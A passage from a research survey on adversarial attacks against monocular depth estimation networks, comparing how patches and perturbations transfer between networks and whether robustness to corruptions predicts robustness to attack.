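The saliency maps help to explain this. They show how strongly each pixel affects the predicted depth, but not whether brightening the pixel raises or lowers it. Suppose two networks estimate a car's depth from the same two road pixels, $a$ and $b$. The first computes $3a-3b$ and the second $3a+3b$, so both saliency maps have a value of 3 at each pixel. An attacker who raises $a$ by 0.1 and lowers $b$ by 0.1 increases the first network's output by 0.6 and leaves the second's unchanged. If the second network computed $3b-3a$ instead, its saliency map would be the same, but its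 output would fall by 0.6.

Real networks combine thousands of road pixels, so they have many more ways to differ. One might estimate the road's width from the lane markings and another from the kerbs. An optimised patch uses fine patterns that happen to shift one network's calculation in the direction the attacker wants. A patch that changed the cue itself, for example by making the lane look narrower or wider, might transfer better, because any network that estimated distance from lane width would be misled in the same way. A person might also be misled, or at least notice the change. None of these studies tested this kind of patch.

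### Patches on the back of a car

The clearest transfer results are in the supplement to Cheng and colleagues' 2022 study of patches on obstacles. They used each of three self-supervised networks to make a patch for the back of a black SUV, then tested every patch on all three networks. The table gives the mean depth error in metres.

| Patch made for | Error of ManyDepth | Error of Depth Hints | Error of Monodepth2 |
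|---|---|---|---|
| ManyDepth | 5.88 | 1.93 | 4.65 |
| Depth Hints | 0.52 | 10.03 | 9.04 |
| Monodepth2 | 0.30 | 1.90 | 12.84 |

Transferred patches were by far the most effective against Monodepth2. Patches from the two surrogates caused 36% and 70% as much error as a patch made for Monodepth2 itself. The equivalent figures were 19% with either surrogate for Depth Hints, and 5% and 9% for ManyDepth. Transfer depended more on the target than on the surrogate. Monodepth2 was also the easiest of the three to fool in most white-box tests.

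A patch covers part of the car, so even a harmless sticker might change the prediction a little. For a rough idea of how much, Monodepth2's error was 0.65 metres in another test in the supplement, which used a patch disguised so heavily that it was almost identical to an ordinary picture. The errors of 4.65 and 9.04 metres are far larger, so those two patches clearly transferred. ManyDepth's errors of 0.30 and 0.52 metres may be no more than any sticker would cause.

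The patch made on Depth Hints caused an error of 9.04 metres on Monodepth2, but the patch made on Monodepth2 caused an error of only 1.90 metres on Depth Hints. Shared weaknesses alone can't explain this difference, because both directions involve the same two networks. Perhaps a patch has to contain a broadly effective pattern to fool Depth Hints, while Monodepth2 can be fooled by patterns that work on no other network. If so, an attacker would do better with a surrogate that is harder to fool. ManyDepth is a partial counterexample. It had the lowest white-box error, yet its patch did only about half as much damage to Monodepth2 as the Depth Hints patch did.

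Patches generally transferred better between vehicles than between networks. The researchers also made Monodepth2 patches for the SUV, a blue sedan and a grey truck, and moved each patch to the other two vehicles. The transferred patches caused errors of 5.37 to 9.66 metres, or 46% to 85% of the error caused by the patch made for that vehicle.

These results are much better for the attacker than those of Wong and colleagues, possibly because a patch can change pixels by any amount and this one only had to make the car appear as far away as possible, not at a chosen depth. The similarity of the networks may also have helped. All three learned from KITTI's video and stereo pairs, and Depth Hints largely follows Monodepth2's method. Another team's private network might have much less in common with Monodepth2.

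### Hardened networks as surrogates

Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether perturbations transfer among four versions of Monodepth2: the original and three hardened by adversarial training. One hardened version learned by view synthesis, one from pseudo-labels, and one by contrastive training, which makes the encoder produce similar features for a clean image and an attacked one. All four share an architecture, and the hardened versions started from the original's weights, so perturbations should transfer among them about as easily as they can between any networks.

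The attack changed up to a tenth of a car's pixels. The table gives the mean depth error in metres, with white-box results in bold.

| Attack made on | Original | View synthesis | Pseudo-labels | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | **6.08** | 0.25 | 0.55 | 1.35 |
| View synthesis | 0.52 | **0.25** | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Pseudo-labels | 1.09 | 0.29 | **0.94** | 0.65 |
| Contrastive | 2.65 | 0.22 | 0.27 | **1.75** |

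Attacks made on the hardened versions did little damage to the original. The attack made on the view-synthesis version caused an error of 0.52 metres, compared with 6.08 metres for the white-box attack. The researchers consider this low transferability another advantage of view synthesis, because anyone who obtained the hardened network could not use it effectively to attack other networks.

But that attack had hardly worked on its own surrogate, where the error was only 0.25 metres, and it did twice as much damage to the original. The attacks made on the other two hardened versions also did more damage to the original, with errors of 1.09 and 2.65 metres, compared with 0.94 and 1.75 metres on their own surrogates. All three attacks were weak on the networks they were made for, but their effect transferred fully to the original.

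The attack's loss function may have weakened these perturbations further. It rewards greater predicted depth and penalises the number of changed pixels. On a hardened network, changing more pixels increases the predicted depth only slightly, so the optimisation may change very few. Counting the pixels each attack changed would show whether this happened.

The view-synthesis column also shows the warning sign mentioned earlier, a transfer attack beating a white-box one. The attack transferred from the pseudo-label version caused an error of 0.29 metres, compared with 0.25 for the white-box attack, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

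### Why hardened classifiers made better surrogates

Awad and colleagues found the opposite for image classifiers, where noise made on adversarially trained networks transferred better on average. They tested eight surrogates and sixteen larger targets, and half of each group was adversarially trained. The table shows the share of attacked images that the targets still classified correctly, so a lower number means better transfer.

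| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Their explanation is that adversarial training makes networks rely on meaningful features that many networks share. To support this, they mapped which pixels in an ostrich image influenced two versions of one classifier. The adversarially trained version depended on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version depended more on feather texture and the background. By this reasoning, an attack on the ostrich's shape should work on more networks than an attack on its feather texture. The maps cover only a few examples, so the explanation is plausible but not well tested.

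The strength of the attack relative to the one used in training could explain much of the disagreement with the depth study. Awad and colleagues hardened their networks with a budget of 2 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255 and attacked them with a budget of 16. PGD with a budget of 5 already cut the hardened surrogates' accuracy to between 4% and 8%, so the stronger attacks almost certainly succeeded on the surrogates themselves. Cheng and colleagues let the attacker alter a tenth of the pixels in both training and testing, and the attacks on the hardened surrogates mostly failed.

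The attack method also differed. The classifier study used momentum integrated gradients, which is designed to produce perturbations that transfer between networks. At each step, it averages the gradients from 20 copies of the image, ranging from nearly black to full brightness, and carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. This should make the perturbation less specific to the surrogate network. The hardened networks may also have learned different features. The classifiers trained on attacked images of a thousand kinds of object, while Monodepth2 had three extra epochs with attacks on pictures of cars. That training may be too narrow to teach it new features that many other networks share.

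The two studies may not conflict. In the classifier study, hardened surrogates lost their advantage when the target was an ordinary network closely related to the surrogate. DenseNet201 classified 8.5% of images correctly with noise from an ordinary DenseNet121, and 12.0% with noise from a hardened one. The ordinary surrogate also produced the stronger attack between two sizes of EfficientNet (14.4% accuracy, compared with 22.9% for the hardened surrogate) and two sizes of vision transformer (33.9% compared with 39.5%). The versions of Monodepth2 are even more closely related. A fairer test for depth would attack a hardened Monodepth2 with a budget well above the one used to harden it, and then apply the same noise to an unrelated network.

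### Universal noise and repeated queries

Universal perturbations might transfer better than noise made for a single image, because they can't exploit the details of one image and so may rely more on weaknesses that several networks share. *Monocular Depth Estimators* tested whether its noise and patches transferred among six self-supervised networks, and whether a patch optimised on one dataset worked on another. It concludes that public data can be used to attack almost any related model, which is far more pessimistic than the results of Wong and colleagues or Liu and colleagues. Part of the difference may be that this conclusion covers only related models, as all six networks learned by reconstructing views. Also, an attack that works on new data may not work on a new network.

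Query-based attacks don't require the attacker to find a similar surrogate. Depth networks suit them in one respect, because they return a number for every pixel and the attacker can see even a slight improvement. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (2021) demonstrates an attack on two networks using only their depth maps. An evolutionary method keeps a collection of candidate perturbations, varies them at random and retains the most successful.

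The available results for depth suggest that query attacks are slow and do modest damage. The Square Attack mentioned earlier, with its 5,000 queries, caused an error of only 0.92 metres in the original Monodepth2. The errors of the hardened versions were 0.42 metres with view synthesis, 0.57 with contrastive training and 0.71 with pseudo-labels. A weak query attack makes networks look more alike than they are. The original looked about twice as fragile as the view-synthesis version under Square Attack, but 11 times as fragile under Auto-PGD with the same budget.

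Wong and colleagues measured 22 milliseconds per image for Monodepth2, so 5,000 queries would take almost two minutes. That is too slow to attack a moving car frame by frame, but an attacker with access to the car's depth output could prepare a patch in advance. A copy of Depth Hints looks more useful for attacking Monodepth2 than 5,000 queries, but the comparison is loose because the transferred patch could change its pixels by any amount.

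### Which pairs remain untested

Attacks through a shared encoder don't appear in the table below, because the attacker there already has most of the target's weights.

| Pair | Training signal | Architecture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of Monodepth2 | same at first, different hardening | same | weak attacks, but they carry over |
| Monodepth and Monodepth2 | self-supervised | similar | some transfer, less at larger budgets |
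| Monodepth2, Depth Hints and ManyDepth | self-supervised | all convolutional | 5% to 70% of the white-box error |
| PackNet and either Monodepth network | self-supervised | different | no transfer of a chosen rescaling |
| DPT or other surrogates to unnamed targets | unknown | unknown | almost none |
| Two supervised networks | supervised | same or different | untested in these studies |
| Self-supervised and supervised | different | same or different | untested in these studies |
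| Convolutional and transformer, trained alike | same | different | untested in these studies |
| Two sizes of one foundation model | same | same type | untested in these studies |
| Foundation model and a network trained on one dataset | different | same or different | no result for an identified pair |

Among the self-supervised pairs, perturbations seem to transfer better between more similar networks, as they do for classifiers. Self-supervision alone was clearly not enough for good transfer, since PackNet and Monodepth2 are both self-supervised. The comparison is rough because the attacks differed as much as the networks did.

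The last row matters most in practice. An attacker who wants to fool a carmaker's private network will probably start from a public foundation model, because these are easy to obtain and work on any kind of image. Liu and colleagues may have tested such pairs, but we can't tell from their averages. They have already made patches for eight networks covering all three kinds, so trying each patch on the other seven networks would take only 56 more tests and would fill several rows of the table.

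## Does accuracy on unfamiliar images bring resistance to attack?

A depth network can be accurate on degraded images and unfamiliar scenes and still be easy to attack. When Chawla and colleagues replaced convolutional networks with transformers, error under natural corruptions such as fog, blur and noise fell by 23%, but error under two targeted attacks fell by only 7% and 8%.

The latest foundation models learn from tens of millions of varied images, as *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* notes. If this training helps them handle snow or a new city, it might also help them handle faint adversarial noise. But they seem to handle unfamiliar conditions only partly, since *OpenDepth* reports that leading depth models still get much worse in bad weather and poor light.

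### Average error and worst error

A corruption test measures the error under changes that nobody chose to be harmful. An attack looks for the worst change within a budget. Let $g_i$ be the effect of pixel value $i$ on an object's predicted depth, and let $\epsilon$ be the size of the change to every value. For small changes,

$$\text{random signs: } \epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}, \qquad \text{signs chosen by an attacker: } \epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$$

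The first expression gives the typical effect of random noise, which is small because random changes mostly cancel. If all 368,640 colour values of a 640 by 192 image matter equally, the attacker's effect is 607 times as large. Noise that typically changes a car's estimated distance by 1 centimetre when its signs are random could then change it by about 6 metres when the attacker chooses the signs.

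Two networks can also do equally well under random noise and very differently under attack. Suppose one relies on 100 pixel values with a weight of 1 each, and the other on a single value with a weight of 10. Independent random noise of size $\epsilon$ at each pixel typically changes both outputs by $10\epsilon$. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to $\epsilon$ can change the first output by $100\epsilon$ but the second by only $10\epsilon$.

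Fog and brightness changes differ from random noise because they alter neighbouring pixels together. A network can learn to ignore these patterns and still respond strongly to others. A benchmark with 15 or 18 corruptions tests very few of the ways an image can change.

### The same networks under corruption and attack

Chawla and colleagues tested 15 corruptions at the highest of five severity levels, including three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog and JPEG compression. The table compares their all-convolutional network with the one using DeiT for both depth and pose. The errors are mean RMSE in metres on KITTI. For the flip attacks, they are averaged over perturbation budgets of 1, 2 and 4 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

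| Test | Convolutional | Transformer | Reduction in error | Reduction in added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 natural corruptions | 7.683 | 5.918 | 23% | 60% |
| Left-right flip attack | 7.909 | 7.386 | 7% | 15% |
| Upside-down flip attack | 7.354 | 6.795 | 8% | 19% |

The last column is calculated after subtracting each network's error on clean images, 4.855 and 4.783 metres. The transformer reduced the error added by corruptions by more than half, but reduced the error added by attacks by less than a fifth.

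The transformer's advantage under corruptions was also more consistent. It was again 23% when the researchers trained the networks to estimate the camera's focal length and image centre as well, while the advantages under the flip attacks shrank to 2% and 4%.

The difference between robustness to corruption and robustness to attack is clearer when only the depth encoder changes. Chawla and colleagues report that learning depth with a transformer significantly improved robustness to all the corruptions, but it did not reduce the error under their untargeted attack at budgets of 4 and 8.

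The percentages need some caution because once a flip attack has completely flipped the scene, both networks give much the same wrong answer and their errors become similar. Corruptions don't push both networks toward the same answer. The gain under attack can still be large. With PVT, the error under the untargeted attack at a budget of 16 was 27% lower than with the convolutional network, and PVT also handled corruptions better. The two kinds of robustness can therefore improve together, but the size of one gain is a poor guide to the size of the other.

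### Do rankings under corruption match rankings under attack?

Kong, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *RoboDepth*, tested 42 depth networks, including 32 self-supervised ones on corrupted KITTI images. For their main score, they divide a network's error by that of a video-trained Monodepth2 for each of 18 corruptions, then average the ratios as a percentage. Monodepth2 therefore scores 100, and lower is better. MonoViT, in the last row, is a self-supervised network with transformer layers.

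| Network | Training images | All corruptions | Weather and lighting | Blur and sensor faults | Noise and processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | video | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Monodepth2 | stereo pairs | 118 | 111 | 122 | 120 |
| Monodepth2 | both | 124 | 109 | 127 | 136 |
| Depth Hints | stereo pairs | 111 | 100 | 122 | 112 |
| ManyDepth | video | 105 | 105 | 103 | 109 |
| MonoViT | video | 79 | 73 | 82 | 83 |

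Monodepth2 was the easiest of the three older networks to fool in most physical attacks, followed by Depth Hints and then ManyDepth. The corruption ranking has the same order if we use the version of Monodepth2 trained on both video and stereo pairs. If we use the version trained only on video, Monodepth2 is the least fragile of the three, while Depth Hints still does worse than ManyDepth.

Cheng and colleagues attacked versions trained on both, which makes agreement more likely. But their later study used larger images, and the high-resolution results don't help, because the row for the version trained on both matches the video-only row in every column. This is presumably a copying mistake.

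Higher accuracy on clean images did not bring greater robustness, even to corruptions. Kong and colleagues found that the relationship was flat or inverse and concluded that depth networks overfit to clean test sets. A larger encoder did not make Monodepth2 more robust either. Its score, where higher is worse, rose from 100 with ResNet18 to 113 with ResNet50.

Pretraining on ImageNet helped mainly against changes in weather and lighting. Without it, the video-trained Monodepth2 scored 146 on those corruptions but only 103 on blur and sensor faults. If the benefit varies this much between corruptions, there is little reason to assume that it extends to attacks.

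### Stable features are not enough

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) tested how ordinary image changes affect the largest DINOv2 encoder, ViT-g, with the one-layer depth head released alongside it. Frost raised the RMSE on NYUv2 by 0.12, presumably in metres. The attack by Belousov and colleagues on the much smaller ViT-S raised it by 5.86 metres with pixel changes of at most 3 out of 255. The encoders and heads differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain most of the nearly fiftyfold gap.

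The study also used a perturbation to make many versions of each image and measured how widely their features spread. Images with a wider spread had larger depth errors. This makes sense for ordinary damage, which changes the features in a direction that isn't chosen to affect depth, so a larger change usually does more harm. The pattern doesn't hold for an attacker who knows the depth head and can choose the direction.

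*OpenDepth* starts from an image-editing model and trains it to keep its features stable when an image is damaged. The training uses pairs of clean and damaged images with the same correct depth. One part of the loss rewards similar features for both images in the first four transformer blocks, and another trains the network to recover the clean image. This resembles the feature hardening that Kowalczuk and colleagues tried, except that the damage is not computed to fool the network.

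The paper describes the result as true perturbation invariance, based partly on a plot of features from 20 scenes under six kinds of damage. This is good evidence of invariance to fog, blur and similar damage, but the invariance may not extend to perturbations computed with the network's own gradient.

### Changing the scene instead of the pixels

Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, changed the scene itself. They used Infinigen, a program that builds realistic 3D scenes from random settings, to make 38 scenes, each with a chair, desk, cabinet, fish or cactus as its main object. They varied one thing at a time, such as the camera angle, the lighting or the object's material, which produced 13,693 versions. Because a computer renders the scenes, the true depth is known exactly.

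The benchmark covers nine networks: MiDaS, the first two versions of Depth Anything, ZoeDepth, UniDepthV2, Metric3D V2, Marigold, Depth Pro and MoGe. The table shows how much the relative error on the main object varied between versions of a scene, so a lower value means a more stable network. A dolly zoom moves the camera while changing the focal length, so that the object stays about the same size in the image.

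| Change | MiDaS | Depth Anything | Depth Anything V2 | UniDepthV2 | Depth Pro | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly zoom | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Camera roll | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Object bent or reshaped | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| New materials throughout the scene | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Object partly hidden | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
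| Lighting | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| All changes | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

Changes to the camera were among the hardest for the networks to handle, although rolling it only rotates the picture. After a roll, Depth Pro predicted that the middle of a fish was nearest to the camera instead of its head. Thin bars in front of a chair made Depth Anything V2 predict a nearly vertical seat. Lighting affected the predictions much less, even with strong shadows. Depth Anything V2 was more stable than MiDaS overall but no better under camera roll, so more varied training data did not help equally with every change.

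More accurate networks were generally more stable. Across all nine networks, the rankings by average error and by stability have a correlation of about 0.8. However, Depth Pro had the lowest error but was slightly less stable than UniDepthV2, Metric3D V2 and Depth Anything V2.

That last result depends on how the researchers aligned the predictions. They fitted a separate scale and shift to the object in each image, which removes any error that moves or stretches the whole object in depth. When they fitted only a scale, which was possible for five of the networks, Depth Pro was both the most stable and the most accurate. An attack that made a whole car appear farther away could go undetected under either method.

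Stability can also come from ignoring what is in the picture. When the researchers added an odd bump to a desk, Depth Pro detected the bump but got its size wrong, while UniDepthV2 predicted an almost flat surface, like that of an ordinary desk. A network that relies on how objects usually look might resist some misleading patterns, but it would also miss real obstacles with unusual shapes.

### Searching for a bad viewpoint

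Nugent and colleagues chose their changes without looking at the networks' errors. *Breaking Depth Estimation Models with Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, a 2025 project at Carnegie Mellon University, searches for camera positions that maximize the errors of MiDaS, ZoeDepth and two versions of Depth Anything.

The search uses a differentiable renderer, which can compute how a small movement of the camera changes every pixel of the picture. Combined with the depth network's gradient, this shows which way to move the camera to increase the error. The Carnegie Mellon team describes the camera with nine numbers, three for position and six for orientation, and uses ten indoor scenes. For two points where the first is truly farther away, the loss is

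$$\ell = \log(1+e^{-\Delta p})$$

where $\Delta p$ is the first point's predicted depth minus the second's. The loss is small when the predicted order is right and large when it is wrong. Maximising it therefore looks for views in which the network confuses near and far. A separate penalty keeps the camera away from walls and furniture.

This method is closer to an attack than a corruption test is, because it uses gradients to search for the worst case. But it can adjust only nine numbers, whereas PGD can adjust hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and every result should be a view that a real camera could record. It can therefore find serious natural failures, but it provides little evidence about the effect of faint noise.

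Even under random rotations, the share of pixels for which Depth Anything V2 predicted a depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true value fell by about 25% relative to its average. Its predictions were particularly poor on reflective and transparent surfaces. A gradient search found worse failures than either random sampling or an evolutionary search, so an average over random views understates how badly a network can fail. Depth Anything V2 was more robust than MiDaS under the gradient search.

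These results are preliminary. The camera sometimes passed through objects despite the penalty, causing large jumps in error that no real camera would produce. Searches from the same starting point also gave different results, so some of the differences between networks could come from the search.

### From ordinary failures to attacks

Nugent and colleagues write that an insufficiently robust depth model is vulnerable to adversarial attacks. This is reasonable for changes that an attacker can make. If thin bars or an unusual material spoil a prediction, an attacker can add them to the scene. Attackers can rarely roll a victim's camera, so a failure under camera roll is less useful to them.

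Passing a test does not establish that a network will resist attack, only that the changes in that test did little harm. Depth Anything was more stable than MiDaS in the procedural scenes, but the road patches of Liu and colleagues shifted its predictions more than those of MiDaS. This comparison covers only one pair of networks, and the two studies may have used different versions of MiDaS. The earlier doubts about how Liu and colleagues converted disparity to depth also apply.

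RobustDepth, which was trained on simulated bad weather, had the lowest error of the four networks under Zheng and colleagues' optimised vehicle pattern, but its error also increased the most compared with a random pattern. Weather training may have reduced error under both patterns, but more under the random one.

Ordinary tests probably predict resistance to an attack best when the attack resembles the test. Streaks of light from a scratched lens cover are more like glare than PGD noise, so a glare test might help identify networks that are vulnerable to the streaks. To check whether ordinary tests also predict resistance to PGD and optimised patches, one could attack the nine networks that Nugent and colleagues tested, using the same scenes and a scale and shift fixed on the clean image. The networks' ranking under attack could then be compared with their ranking in the original tests.
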